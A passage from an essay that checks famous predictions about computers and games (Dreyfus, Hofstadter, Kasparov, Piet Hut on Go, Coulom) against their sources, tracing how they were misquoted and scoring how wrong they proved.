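Papert's memo, dated January 1968 and marked as a draft, has a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess" with a subsection called "Nor Can Dreyfus". Papert admitted that the subsection was a debating point, but he followed it with the serious question of whether Greenblatt's program counted as a "significant development". If it did, Dreyfus's way of locating the limits of computers had already failed. If it did not, because it was no champion and did not think like a person, then Dreyfus had no reason to call researchers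 deluded for aiming at ordinary human competence. Papert was defending his own field and its leaders, but Dreyfus had left himself open to the question by his wording.

### Dreyfus's replies

Dreyfus replied to SIGART that it had misquoted him and that he had stated a fact rather than made a prediction. Martin and Williams list a statement by him in the newsletter under 1966. If that statement is this reply, the date must be too early, because they date the game to 1967.

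Dreyfus made the same defence in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler had taken him to mean that no computer would ever play even amateur chess. Dreyfus called this a distortion, quoted the full passage, and said it had correctly described the programs of 1965. He was right about that passage, but he also made a new judgement about the future in his book. He wrote that MacHack seemed to have stopped improving and had lost all its recent tournament games, and that the limitations of digital computers would lead one to expect this.

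The book is more cautious than the paper in one respect. Instead of "doomed to failure", Dreyfus wrote that chess programs of this kind were bound to run into difficulties sooner or later, and that how far they could go was an empirical question. He also renumbered the four areas, moving chess from Area IV in the paper to Area III in the book. Area IV of the book is everyday, non-formal behaviour, where he thought attempts to program adult intelligence must fail. A reader who knows the paper's numbering can easily take that verdict to be about chess.

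The philosopher Bernard Williams, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, found Dreyfus's admission of his defeat "a trifle" graceless and was tired of hearing about the ten-year-old. In a letter to the editors, Dreyfus conceded that a catalogue of past failures did not prove intelligent machines impossible, but he still summed up his position as "computers can't be clever". His argument in the letter was about whether anyone could spell out notions like giving, needing and wanting for a computer. Although it was not about chess, the slogan helps explain why people remembered him as having said "never".

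### Which versions are fair

The most distorted version turns Dreyfus's account of one ten-year-old's win over one program into a claim about all computers. Martin and Williams quote a *Newsweek* article of May 1997 that says Dreyfus, whom it misnames "Herbert", bluntly asserted that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. They also cite the *New York Times* for a similar claim in 1984.

The day after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the philosopher Daniel Dennett appeared on television with Dreyfus and said that only thirty years earlier Dreyfus had been sure no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus read out an often misreported passage from his 1965 paper and replied that he had said "from the beginning" that computers could in principle play world-champion chess. Twenty years later, Dennett told the BBC that Dreyfus had in effect said computers would never play good chess because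 they lacked intuition.

| Version | Verdict |
|---|---|
| In 1965 no program could play even amateur chess | Fair as a report of what he wrote |
| Digital computers would make no significant progress at chess | Fair, from the summary of the 1965 paper |
| Computers could never play chess | False: he wrote that they already played it, badly |
| No computer would ever beat a ten-year-old | False |
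| Computers would never play good chess (Dennett, 2017) | Arguable |
| Computers could not achieve competent chess play (Keenable, 2026) | Arguable |
| He always said computers could in principle play championship chess (Dreyfus, 1997) | Arguable |

Dreyfus's own version, in his reply on television, is accurate but incomplete. In the paper, he does accept that a computer could in principle calculate the whole of chess, and a machine that did so would beat any champion. But his reply left out that no physical computer could finish the calculation, and that he was pessimistic about the programs people could actually write.

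Martin and Williams reject Dennett's version because calling chess "uncomputable" did not mean that computers would never play it well. They are right about the word, but the summary is harder to explain away, because if digital computers could make no significant progress in chess from their 1965 level, they would never play it well. But Dreyfus also said that only experiments could settle the matter and that he did not know what mediocre chess would require. Keenable's wording has the same difficulty as Dennett's. The entry also breaks the list's own rule that every prediction must have a deadline that has passed, since Dreyfus never set one.

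Both Dennett and Keenable also omit that Dreyfus was writing about digital computers and thought that another kind of machine might succeed. Including this condition would make their paraphrases more accurate, but the forecast would still be wrong, because Deep Blue was a digital computer.

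## Hofstadter, 1979, and Kasparov, 1989: two denials that were really made

Two other famous denials are much clearer than Dreyfus's, which readers could argue about for decades because his paper mixes flat denials with concessions. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone at it. In 1989 Kasparov, then world champion, said that no machine would ever beat him. Both quotations are genuine, and both predictions failed.

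### What Hofstadter predicted

Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds, machines, mathematics, art and music, won a Pulitzer Prize in 1980. One of its later chapters ends with ten "Questions and Speculations" about AI. Hofstadter would not "make so bold as to call them 'Answers'". He described them as personal opinions that might well change as he learned more and as AI developed.

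In 1979, Hofstadter asked, "Will there be chess programs that can beat anyone?" and speculated that the answer was "No." He wrote that there might be programs that could beat anyone at chess, "but they will not be exclusively chess players". They would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people. If invited to play, such a program might answer that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Hofstadter thought that real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", or consider a task from outside it, and that nobody could confine a program with that ability to chess.

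With his opening "No", Hofstadter denied only that a computer could beat every human player at chess without general intelligence. He allowed that a computer might one day beat them all. His prediction has no date, and a single program that could beat anyone at chess but do nothing else would refute it.

Deep Blue was very nearly that program in 1997, when it beat the world champion without having general intelligence. One close match did not prove that it could beat every player, but later programs have removed that doubt. Frederic Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, puts the best of them at about 3600 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851. By the usual formula, a player rated that far below an opponent would expect to score between one and two points in a hundred games. The figure is rough, because programs and people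 seldom play each other in rated games. In a reply to a reader, Friedel cited one expert's estimate that a world champion with unlimited time could hope for one draw in ten games.

The rest of the speculation is harder to judge. Deep Blue did not have general intelligence, so it could not show whether a program with it would be temperamental. The chatbots of 2026 will discuss either chess or poetry, but they change the subject when the user wants to rather than out of boredom.

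### Why he expected it

In the mid-1970s, when Hofstadter was writing the book, the best chess programs played like good amateurs. He later told his former student Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher, that Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and strong chess player, had influenced him. Hearst argued that experts choose moves by recognising kinds of position, each of which calls for a kind of strategy. He thought programs without that ability would never reach the level of the best humans.

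Hearst had good evidence about people. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) describes a 1938 study in which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud. Grandmasters examined no more possibilities than the players just below them, but they examined better ones. The psychologist Neil Charness later followed one player's rise from weak amateur to leading Canadian master. After nine years the player was searching no more extensively than before, and had improved by learning more about chess. None of this showed that a machine needed the same skills, and Dreyfus had made a similar leap from people to machines in 1965. But Hofstadter regarded Dreyfus as one of the "enemy", because Hofstadter believed that computers could in principle do whatever a brain does.

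### A careful copy with three slips

The computer scientist Ernest Davis looked up the passage after Kasparov's first match against Deep Blue, in 1996, and quoted it in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. His quotation has "programs that" where Hofstadter wrote "programs which", "chess programs" for "chess players", and "tempermental" for "temperamental". None of these slips changes the prediction, but they show that a specialist with the book in hand could still miscopy it. A small difference between two versions of a quotation is therefore weak evidence that anyone altered it on purpose.

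Davis cites page 678 of the 1979 edition. An editor's note in Hofstadter's essay *Sounds Like Bach*, published by Outlook India, places a speculation about music from the same list on pages 676–677, which is consistent with Davis's citation. A reader quoting from another copy gave the pages as 684–686, so anyone checking the reference also needs to know the edition.

Davis's omissions matter more than his copying errors. He left out Hofstadter's warning that his opinions might change, and he ended the quotation before the explanation about jumping out of the system. Davis did keep the label "Speculation", and he discussed the explanation in his own words.

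Davis also declared the prediction "thoroughly disproved", which was premature. Kasparov had just won the match, and Davis himself claimed only that Deep Blue could beat "almost anyone". He was right that the machine was narrow. It could not define checkmate or answer whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

Davis still thought Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. The 1997 match undermined that argument. According to Hoekenga, Kasparov again played in an "anticomputer" style and won the first game. In the second he offered a pawn, expecting the machine to take it, but Deep Blue continued its attack instead and Kasparov resigned. Davis had foreseen that a later program might win, and maintained that the power to abstract would still matter elsewhere, which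 may be true.

### What Hofstadter said afterwards

Hofstadter had started to change his mind before the 1997 match. After Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in February 1996, Hofstadter told a reporter, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings.

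Hofstadter was right to stop treating unbeatable chess as a sign of general intelligence. The only alternative was to say that Deep Blue had general intelligence, and a program that could not explain checkmate plainly did not. A critic could still accuse him of moving the goalposts, since he changed his view once a machine was close to achieving unbeatable chess. Having been wrong about chess, he also had less reason to trust his judgement about what other skills required.

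Stanford University's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia* announced a series of public meetings that Hofstadter organised in autumn 1997 on whether computers were approaching human creativity, with chess and Go among the first topics. Two years later, in a preface to the book's twentieth-anniversary edition, he considered revising the text. Times Higher Education's *Why being stranded is so inspiring* (2000), a review by the mathematician John Casti, reports that he was tempted to update the "completely wrong prediction" about chess programs, though that description may be Casti's own. Hofstadter left the prediction alone because he was no longer the person who had written the book.

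Hofstadter was later sometimes dismissive and sometimes blunt about his mistake. In 2007 he said he would not have predicted that "a rather boring kind of chess program architecture" would defeat the champion. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, an extract from a 2013 profile, quotes him as saying that Deep Blue plays very good chess, but "so what?", because that reveals nothing about how people play. At a meeting with Google engineers in May 2014, he admitted he had been "dead wrong". Mitchell attended the meeting but took her quotations from her interview with him afterwards, so he may have worded it differently at the meeting.

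Hofstadter had accepted fairly readily that chess was shallower than he had thought, but music troubled him far more. In the same list he had speculated that no program would write beautiful music until it had emotions as complex as ours, and he told Mitchell he would have "staked my life" on that. His warning that his opinions might change therefore doesn't show that he held them weakly. In 1995 he came across EMI, a program by David Cope that cuts up a composer's works and recombines the fragments in the same style. When Hofstadter played audiences a mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI, nearly all the composition and theory faculty at the Eastman School of Music mistook the program's piece for the real one. He wrote in *Sounds Like Bach* that the day music turned out to be pattern alone would be "a very dark day indeed".

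### What Kasparov told Thierry Paunin

Kasparov's denial comes from an interview in issue 55 of the French games magazine *Jeux & Stratégie*, published in 1989. The interviewer, Thierry Paunin, pointed out that two top grandmasters had lost to computers, Portisch to Leonardo and Larsen to Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue. He added that Kasparov was well known for his strong views on the subject, and asked, "Will a computer be world champion, one day ...?"

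The chess historian Edward Winter gives Kasparov's reply in English in *Chess and Computers*. It begins with "Ridiculous!" Kasparov said that a machine would always be a machine, and that players would use it as a tool for training and preparation. "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" he declared. He added that no program would ever surpass human intelligence, which for him included intuition and imagination. He asked Paunin whether he could imagine a machine writing a novel or poetry, or replacing him as the interviewer.

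Winter says he translated the exchange from French, but does not say which language Kasparov spoke. If Kasparov answered in Russian or English, the famous version is a translation of a translation. Translation could have made "Ridiculous!" sharper or milder than Kasparov's original word, so neither its tone nor the difference between "surpass" and "equal" is reliable enough to support an argument.

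The substance of Kasparov's remark is better supported. He denied the possibility several times in one answer, and a later reader confirmed the remark in an online copy of the magazine. Kasparov made a similar claim that year after winning two games against Deep Thought. Hoekenga quotes him as saying that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people. "That's impossible," he concluded.

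### Scoring Kasparov's claims

Kasparov made several claims in 1989, and they have fared differently.

| Claim | What has happened | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No computer will be world champion | Programs are far stronger than any champion, but none has held the title | False about strength, true about the title |
| No machine will ever beat him | Deep Blue won a game in February 1996 and a match in May 1997 | False |
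| A machine will always be a tool for players | Players prepare with chess programs, which can also beat them | True but incomplete |
| No program will ever surpass human intelligence | Programs surpass people at chess, Go and a growing number of other tasks | False for many tasks, open for intelligence as a whole |
| A machine cannot write a novel or poetry | Chatbots write both on request | False |
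| A machine cannot conduct an interview | Chatbots can ask questions and follow up the answers | False |
| A computer cannot write the best plays | Critics have no agreed test | Impossible to score |

Kasparov's claim about his own defeat is the easiest to judge, and it held for about seven years. He later hinted that a human had helped Deep Blue in the second game of the 1997 match, which would mean that a machine alone had not beaten him. Hoekenga found no real evidence for this, and IBM gave Kasparov the machine's printouts the day after the match. Even if a human did help in 1997, Kasparov's loss in February 1996 refutes his claim.

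Kasparov's remarks about novels and interviews were questions, though he clearly expected the answer "no", and that answer held up much longer. In 2007, ten years after the match, Hoekenga could still write that no computer could do any of the other things on Kasparov's list. Kasparov had not said that the novel or the poems must be good, so the existence of machine-written ones is enough to settle those questions. His claim about human intelligence as a whole has no deadline, so events could disprove it but cannot confirm it.

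### The assumption they shared

Kasparov and Hofstadter both assumed that a computer able to beat the best human chess player would also be able to do much else that people do. Hofstadter thought such a computer was possible, so he allowed for a machine champion that talked about poetry. Kasparov thought it was impossible and concluded that no computer would beat him. Deep Blue showed that their assumption was false, but it proved nothing about whether a machine could have general intelligence, which is what they disagreed about.

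Hofstadter and Kasparov drew different lessons from the same game in February 1996. Hofstadter decided that chess did not require thought. Kasparov wrote in Time's *THE DAY THAT I SENSED A NEW KIND OF INTELLIGENCE* that he got his "first glimpse of artificial intelligence" when Deep Blue offered him a pawn, which he called "a wonderful and extremely human move".

Kasparov has since abandoned both the prediction and the assumption. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books, 2010), he recalled being champion when computers "challenged, then surpassed, human chess players". In 2018 he told a San Francisco conference that people had once expected a machine's victory over the strongest player to be "the dawn of artificial intelligence" (Fortune, 2018). By August 2026, in an interview that Friedel excerpts, he was saying that chess had turned out to be relatively easy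 for machines, while things a toddler does without effort, such as recognising a face, were extraordinarily difficult to automate.

### Whether these were AI researchers' forecasts

Hofstadter's speculation counts as a forecast by an AI researcher, though not by a specialist in computer chess. He called himself "a fledgling AI person" when recalling his early years in the field, and he distanced himself from it almost as soon as he joined. He relied on a psychologist for his claims about chess. He also volunteered the prediction in a popular book, so it shows what one unusual researcher believed and very little about what his colleagues would have said.

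Kasparov was not an AI researcher, but he knew better than anyone what it took to beat him, and he studied his opponents. Raymond Keene reported in *Deep end* that before playing Deep Thought in October 1989, Kasparov examined its earlier games and found that it coped badly with slow strategic pressure and unfamiliar openings. He exploited both weaknesses. He was therefore a good judge of the machines of 1989, but he had no special knowledge of how quickly they would improve. Deep Thought examined about 750,000 positions a second. By 1997, Deep Blue was about 270 times faster, enough to look nearly four turns further ahead by Simon and Munakata's estimate of the branching factor.

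Kasparov's reply may not have been typical. He had a personal stake in the answer, and some other leading players had long thought a computer champion possible. Paunin also mentioned Kasparov's strong views before asking for them.

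## Piet Hut, 1997: a hundred years before a computer wins at Go

On 29 July 1997, eleven weeks after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, The New York Times published George Johnson's *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*, an article on Go, which computers still played badly. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," Piet Hut told Johnson, "maybe even longer." After AlphaGo beat a professional eighteen years later, writers began to cite Hut's remark as evidence that experts had thought a computer victory at Go was a century away.

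Johnson correctly introduced Hut as an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and "a fan of the game". Hut played Go, but nothing in the article suggests that he had worked on programs for it. He hedged his prediction with "may", which allows for an earlier win, and "maybe even longer", which allows for a later one.

Hut certainly made the prediction. The newspaper corrected the article on 11 August, but only to fix Johnson's definition of "ply", a term from computer chess. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, Johnson asked Hut for his reaction. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," Hut replied by email. "It's really stunning." Johnson quoted the email in a follow-up article, which the Deccan Herald reprinted.

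### The other people Johnson quoted

Johnson quoted five other people in 1997. All of them talked about what made Go difficult or different from chess, and he reported no prediction from any of them of when a computer would win at Go.

David Fotland, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, had written The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs. He called brute-force searching "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and said that a program had to "play smart like a person". His own program recognised about 1,100 patterns of stones, each of which suggested a series of moves, and had about 200 strategic ideas, such as "attack a weak group". With this knowledge, it considered only five or ten of the roughly 200 moves available in a typical turn.

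Chen Zhixing, a retired chemistry professor from Guangzhou, had spent six years on HandTalk, which had won several recent tournaments. He called Go "the highest intellectual game" and compared a sequence of moves to a melody, but neither remark is a prediction of how long computers would take to master the game.

Hans Berliner, the chess programmer who remembered laughing at Simon's prediction, explained why it is hard to tell who is winning at Go. At world championship level, he said, losing a single pawn may decide a chess game 99 per cent of the time, but a Go player can lose a whole battle at the edge of the board and still win elsewhere. That same week he told Peterson (1997), in *Silicon Champions of the Game*, that chess had shown brute force to be "a practical way of doing things". Peterson, who gave no date for Go either, reported that the Go program was the farthest from championship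 level of all the programs exhibited at that week's AI conference in Providence.

The last two, Tim Klinger and David Mechner, were doctoral students at New York University who were refining an algorithm to recognise whether a group of stones could escape capture. Klinger said that chess players begin with everything on the board, whereas Go players "start from nothing and build". Mechner, a top-ranked amateur, said people were good at "fuzzy concepts". A person can see that several stones might end up connected, but it is hard to explain that "might" to a computer.

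Of the people in the article, these five could best speak for the researchers. Two had written leading Go programs, one was an authority on computer chess, and two hoped to enter the Go tournaments soon. Any of them may have been as pessimistic as Hut. Johnson may have asked them for a date and received none, or received one and left it out.

### Johnson's own argument

Johnson made the most detailed case himself. A chess player has about 35 legal moves each turn and a Go player about 200, so looking 14 moves ahead, counting both sides, produces 35¹⁴ lines of play in chess and 200¹⁴ in Go. A program can discard most of them without following them to the end, which at best reduces the total to about its square root. For chess that is 35⁷, or 64 billion, close to Johnson's "50 or 60 billion". For Go it is 200⁷, or about 13 thousand trillion, which he gave as ten thousand trillion. A Go computer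 as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half for each move.

A search that takes a year and a half does not imply a wait of a hundred years. Finishing it in three minutes would require a computer about 260,000 times as fast, which is 18 doublings. If speed doubles every eighteen months to two years, that takes 27 to 36 years from 1997, so a computer would be able to search Go to this depth sometime between 2024 and 2033.

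Johnson's better argument was that such a search would not help. A chess program can estimate who is ahead by adding up the pieces at the end of each line, counting a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9. In Go all the stones are alike, and a single move can turn a player's territory into the opponent's. I. J. Good had discussed this difficulty in 1965 in "The Mystery of Go", a *New Scientist* article that is the subject of a post on Isegoria. Nobody could work out from the difficulty how many years a solution would take.

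Johnson also wrote, directly after Hut's remarks, that a computer's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". Hut did not make this claim, although later writers often quote it together with his remarks. In 2016 Johnson withdrew it, writing that it "doesn't seem so true anymore".

### The Ing prize

The article ends with the Ing Foundation's offer of $1.4 million for a program that beat a human champion. Johnson called winning the prize perhaps "an impossible dream". The offer was due to expire in 2000, and he joked that "Go programmers are hoping it will be extended for another century or two." This is the only sentence in the article that connects programmers with a century, and it names none of them. A hurried reader could easily combine it with Hut's remark and conclude that the programmers had made the estimate.

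Accounts of the prize disagree about whom the program had to beat. Johnson wrote that it was a champion. *1998 ING Cup* (1998), a British Go Association page on computer-go.info introducing the contest, describes the opponent as a newly qualified Taiwanese professional. The prize list on the same site has trainees at every level. Fotland, who competed for the money, writes on his website, Smart Games, that the top prize required beating a top professional in a best-of-seven series. These are very different tasks, so the claim that "nobody won the Ing prize" means little unless the writer specifies which rules applied.

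Johnson's $1.4 million, Fotland's $1.6 million and the British page's "over one million" are the same 40 million Taiwanese dollars converted at different exchange rates.

Fotland also reports that each program had an hour for all its moves. It lost two points at each of 60, 70 and 80 minutes, and forfeited the game at 90. Johnson's imaginary computer would have far exceeded these limits, since it needed a year and a half per move.

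The deadline passed without an extension. A program called Wulu beat the other entrants at the final contest in Guiyang, China, in November 2000. According to computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships* (2000), it then suffered "three ignominious defeats" against local youngsters at a nine-stone handicap, nine levels below the top prize.

### How wrong was Hut?

A computer beat a professional without a handicap 18.2 years after the article appeared, Lee Sedol after 18.6 years and Ke Jie after 19.8. Hut's hundred years was too long by a factor of between 5 and 5.5, depending on the match. Simon's ten years for chess was too short by a factor of four, so on this measure the two most famous errors about computer games are about equally bad.

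The comparison is a little unfair to Hut, because Simon did not hedge. Suppose Hut meant that a computer had an even chance of winning by 2097, and that the chance was the same each year. The probability of a win within *t* years is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/100), or 13 per cent for twenty years. If he had given that forecast in 1997, his Brier penalty would have been (1 − 0.13)² = 0.76. A flat "not for a hundred years" would have received the maximum of 1. The figure of 0.76 may still be generous to Hut, since someone who thinks programs are very weak would presumably give a win a lower chance in the early years than in later ones.

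Hut also made a second claim, which retellings seldom examine. He said that "a reasonably intelligent person" who learned Go could beat every existing program within a few months, and added, "You don't have to be a Kasparov." Because this claim was about 1997, it can be tested against games from that year and the next.

| Date | Human | Program | Stones given to program | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
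| July 1997 | Janice Kim, professional | HandTalk | 25 | Kim |
| November 1997 | Three trainee professionals | HandTalk | 11 | Program, 2–1 |
| By February 1998 | Jean-loup Gailly, 5 kyu | Go++ | 20 | Gailly |
| By July 1998 | Jean-loup Gailly, 5 kyu | HandTalk | 17 | Gailly |
| August 1998 | Martin Müller, strong amateur | The Many Faces of Go | 29 | Müller |
| November 1998 | Three trainee professionals | The Many Faces of Go | 9 | Humans, 3–0 |

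Kim's game was played at the Providence conference in the same week as Johnson's article. Mechner wrote about it the following year in an essay quoted in a MetaFilter discussion, *the machinery that was built up for computer chess is pretty useless* (2014). He recalled the audience laughing in disbelief at the size of the handicap, and compared Kim's first stone to "a lone paratrooper dropped into an enemy garrison". According to Müller's *Computer Go Game Records*, she won by only a few points, and the moves are lost because the organiser closed the program too quickly. Müller won his own game by six points and analyses it in *Two Representative Computer Go Games*. He thought the program's mistake was to fight a stronger opponent on equal terms when it could have protected its enormous lead with slow, safe moves.

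Gailly's games are the most useful for testing Hut's claim. Amateur Go grades run from about 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan, and the weaker player customarily gets one handicap stone for each grade of difference. The trainees were about 6 dan, so HandTalk's result with 11 stones suggests a strength of about 6 kyu. Gailly, a 5 kyu player, gave HandTalk a 17-stone handicap and still won, which suggests a strength of only 22 kyu, barely above a beginner. Computer-go.info attributes this to the many games he had spent learning to exploit the program's weaknesses, which could be worth nine stones or more. He also played the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the one that competed for the Ing prize.

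Hut was therefore probably right about a learner who practised against one program and studied its mistakes, but less clearly right about someone playing it for the first time. In 1998 a ten-year-old, Saori Ishihara, lost without a handicap to HandTalk's successor by 8.5 points, having lost to HandTalk the year before. In an account in computer-go.info's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup* (1998), Chen wrote that she had been 5 kyu in 1995–96, so she had been playing for far longer than a few months. He thought she was weak at reading life and death and was improving slowly. His remark that children generally got better at Go faster than programs did supports Hut's general point.

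Go programs now give handicaps to human players instead of receiving them. Lantz's *go lives* describes a game in which the program KataGo gave the professional Shin Jinseo a two-stone handicap.

### Whether the reasons were good

The only reason Johnson reported Hut as giving was that the programs were weak. Their weakness showed how far they had to improve, but not how long that would take. Computer chess offered a rough guide. In 1967 MacHack played like a modest club player, and thirty years later Deep Blue beat the world champion. By 1997 HandTalk played Go at a level roughly comparable to MacHack's in chess, at least against opponents who had not studied it. On that precedent, a Go program would beat the best humans in the late 2020s. Anyone who thought Go much harder than chess would have predicted a later date, but Go would have had to be far harder to justify a date as late as 2097.

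Fotland's reasons were better, and half right. Brute force of the kind Deep Blue used never conquered Go, but the first big advance after 1997 came from the Monte Carlo method, not from making programs play like people. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* quotes a 2014 *New Yorker* article that explains the method. To assess a move, the program plays it and then finishes the game many times with random moves. It chooses the move that leads to the most wins. Peter Norvig of Google pointed out that nobody can stop a Go game after twenty moves and say with certainty who is ahead. Johnson had rightly seen judging unfinished positions as the main obstacle, and the method avoided it by playing each game to the end, when the winner is known. As such programs improved, they resembled human players less. Against the former Japanese champion Yoshio Ishida in 2013, a program called Crazy Stone played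 about 360 million random games.

AlphaGo combined this sort of search with neural networks that had learned from human games and from playing against themselves. Self-play had already worked for backgammon by 1997. Peterson described TD-Gammon, a program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM that had taught itself the game this way and become very strong. He added that neural networks had generally not worked as well for chess, checkers or Go. That fairly described the research at the time, but a reader who took it as a permanent fact about Go would have made the same mistake as Hut.

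### Other estimates, 1998 to 2006

The British Go Association made another forecast in October 1998, telling journalists that there was "little prospect" of a program winning the top Ing prize "for at least ten years". The forecast appeared on the same page as Chen's account of Ishihara, which describes the task as beating the trainees without a handicap. About fifteen years later, programs began to win games without a handicap against amateurs of about the trainees' strength, taking four of seven from Ching-Nung Lin, a 6 dan, in July 2013. The forecast was correct, but it set only a minimum, so it would also have been correct if the task had taken a hundred years.

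Five years after Johnson's article, Fotland told another *New York Times* reporter that Go programs had seen small improvements but no breakthroughs (Hafner, 2002, *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future*). In the same article, Michael Reiss, who wrote Go4++, thought it unlikely that a program would thrash a strong human "any time soon", and imagined that people would be discussing the problem "for many decades to come". Reiss came closer to Hut's view than any of the other programmers, but he gave no date for a win.

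Both men knew roughly what kind of program would succeed, but this evidently gave them little idea of when it would arrive. Fotland said that the only way to write a strong program in the long run was to have it "learn from its own mistakes", and that no one yet knew how. Reiss had an idea for a program that would learn by analysing professionals' games, but pursuing it would have taken too much time away from updating his existing program. AlphaGo later learned both from human games and from its own play.

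A second century-scale estimate, apparently independent of Hut's, appeared in August 2006. Bob Myers, who ran a website called Intelligent Go, told a reporter that a computer might play Go "using these techniques sometime in the 22nd century", meaning the techniques that worked for chess. He estimated that judging a position took at least 100 times longer in Go and that there were four times as many moves to consider at each turn. According to the Taipei Times (2006), he concluded that Go needed "1,027 times" the computing power of chess.

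The figure of 1,027 is a misprint for 10²⁷. The same article puts the possible moves in chess at "between 1,060 and 1,070", which shows that the newspaper had lost its superscripts. The arithmetic confirms the misprint. At Myers's rate of one doubling every eighteen months, a computer would have reached a factor of 1,027 by 2021, after ten doublings, whereas a factor of 10²⁷ takes about 90 doublings, or 135 years, which gives a date around 2141.

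Even the correct figure depends on an assumption about how far ahead the program looks, which Myers is not quoted as explaining. His two factors give 10²⁷ only if the program looks about 41 moves ahead (100 × 4⁴¹·⁵ ≈ 10²⁷). For the 14 moves in Johnson's example, the factor is only about 27 billion and the date is 2058.

Myers's condition also protects his estimate in a way that Hut's hedges do not. He was predicting how long it would take to play Go using the methods of computer chess. AlphaGo used different methods, so its victory does not show that he was wrong. A retelling that left out "using these techniques" would make his conditional estimate look like a failed prediction.

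The article then described one alternative, from researchers at Microsoft in Cambridge, who had fed about 180,000 professional games into a database so that a program could imitate the players' moves. The program was still weak, at about 10 kyu. One of the researchers, Thore Graepel, later co-wrote the paper that introduced AlphaGo. The reporter concluded that Go was a bastion that "still looks remarkably solid". A month after the article appeared, Kocsis and Szepesvári published the paper on Monte Carlo planning that helped make the next generation of programs much stronger.

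### How the remark became the opinion of AI experts

"The Electronic Holy War", the *New Yorker* article that explained the Monte Carlo method, quoted the hundred-year sentence in full, including both hedges, but credited it to the *Times* article and did not name Hut. Readers could not tell that the words came from an interview with an astrophysicist, and might reasonably have taken them for the newspaper's considered judgement. Go players were discussing the *New Yorker* article by 26 March 2014 in a forum thread, *The Electronic Holy War* (2014).

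Wei's blog post quotes the passage, including Ishida's defeat by Crazy Stone, and concludes that computers had overtaken humans in yet another field. The extract omits that Ishida had given the program a four-stone handicap. Without that fact, Hut's prediction appears to have failed in 2013, more than two years before a program beat a professional on equal terms.

When DeepMind announced in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* correctly identified the speaker as Hut, an "astrophysicist and Go fan". It quoted both of his remarks in full and kept Johnson's sentence about real intelligence separate. Its one error was to say that the moment had arrived "a hundred years or so ahead of schedule". Hut had suggested a wait of a hundred years, which would have ended in 2097, so AlphaGo was about 82 years early.

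The old article reached new readers after Lee Sedol's defeat. On 20 March 2016, five days after the match ended, somebody posted a link to it on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The post drew 50 points and 26 comments. A user also posted the article to Reddit's forum on the future, where Tech Insider found it.

Tech Insider made the most important change by crediting Hut's view to "AI experts". It also gave the prediction in two forms. In the first sentence, the experts thought it "would take at least another century", which removes the "may". In the next, they thought it "could take until the year 2100, if not longer", which keeps both hedges but turns a round hundred years into a calendar date. A reader who saw only the date might think someone had calculated it. Tech Insider also changed Johnson's "human champion" to "a human" in describing the Ing prize, although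 a program that could only beat a beginner would not have won any money.

The error is understandable, because the article quoted several people who worked on game programs, all of whom stressed how hard Go was, and ended with the joke about programmers and centuries. But it was also avoidable, because the article identified Hut as an astrophysicist.

Johnson himself partly supported the broader version. In his follow-up of April 2016, he repeated Hut's words, gave his name and profession, and added, "That was the prevailing wisdom." His recollection deserves some weight because he had talked to the people concerned in 1997 and may have heard more from them than he printed. But he was writing nineteen years later, and he does not say who else had predicted a century. The records from 1997 to 2006 support a weaker claim, that people who worked on Go did not expect a computer to win soon. Hut's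 is the only prediction of a hundred years in those records until Myers's conditional estimate in 2006.

A later account by IT Varsity is even further from the original. IT Varsity wrote that "some computer scientists declared" that an "actual Go-playing computer" would come closer to 2100, when computers were more powerful. This replaces Hut, an astrophysicist, with a group of computer scientists, drops his hedges, and changes the prediction to something that had already happened. People had been writing Go programs since about 1969, and HandTalk was on sale when Hut spoke.

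Keenable's 2026 list of forecasters who missed their deadlines omits Hut, presumably because his hundred years will not be up until 2097. A list limited to expired deadlines can leave out pessimists for decades after a machine has proved them wrong, while it includes optimists as soon as their predicted dates pass.

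## Go as a decade away: from one programmer's guess to what experts thought

On 12 May 2014 *Wired* published an article in which Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, was asked when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said. "But I do not like to make predictions." Less than two years later DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, and its researchers wrote in *Nature* that such a win had been "thought to be at least a decade away". They cited three sources, including the *Wired* article.

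### What Coulom was asked, and what he knew

Alan Levinovitz's article *The Mystery of Go* (2014) shares its title with I. J. Good's 1965 essay. According to American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"* (2014), Levinovitz was covering the UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament held each March whose two finalists earn a match against a leading professional. He asked his question just after Crazy Stone had beaten Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap.

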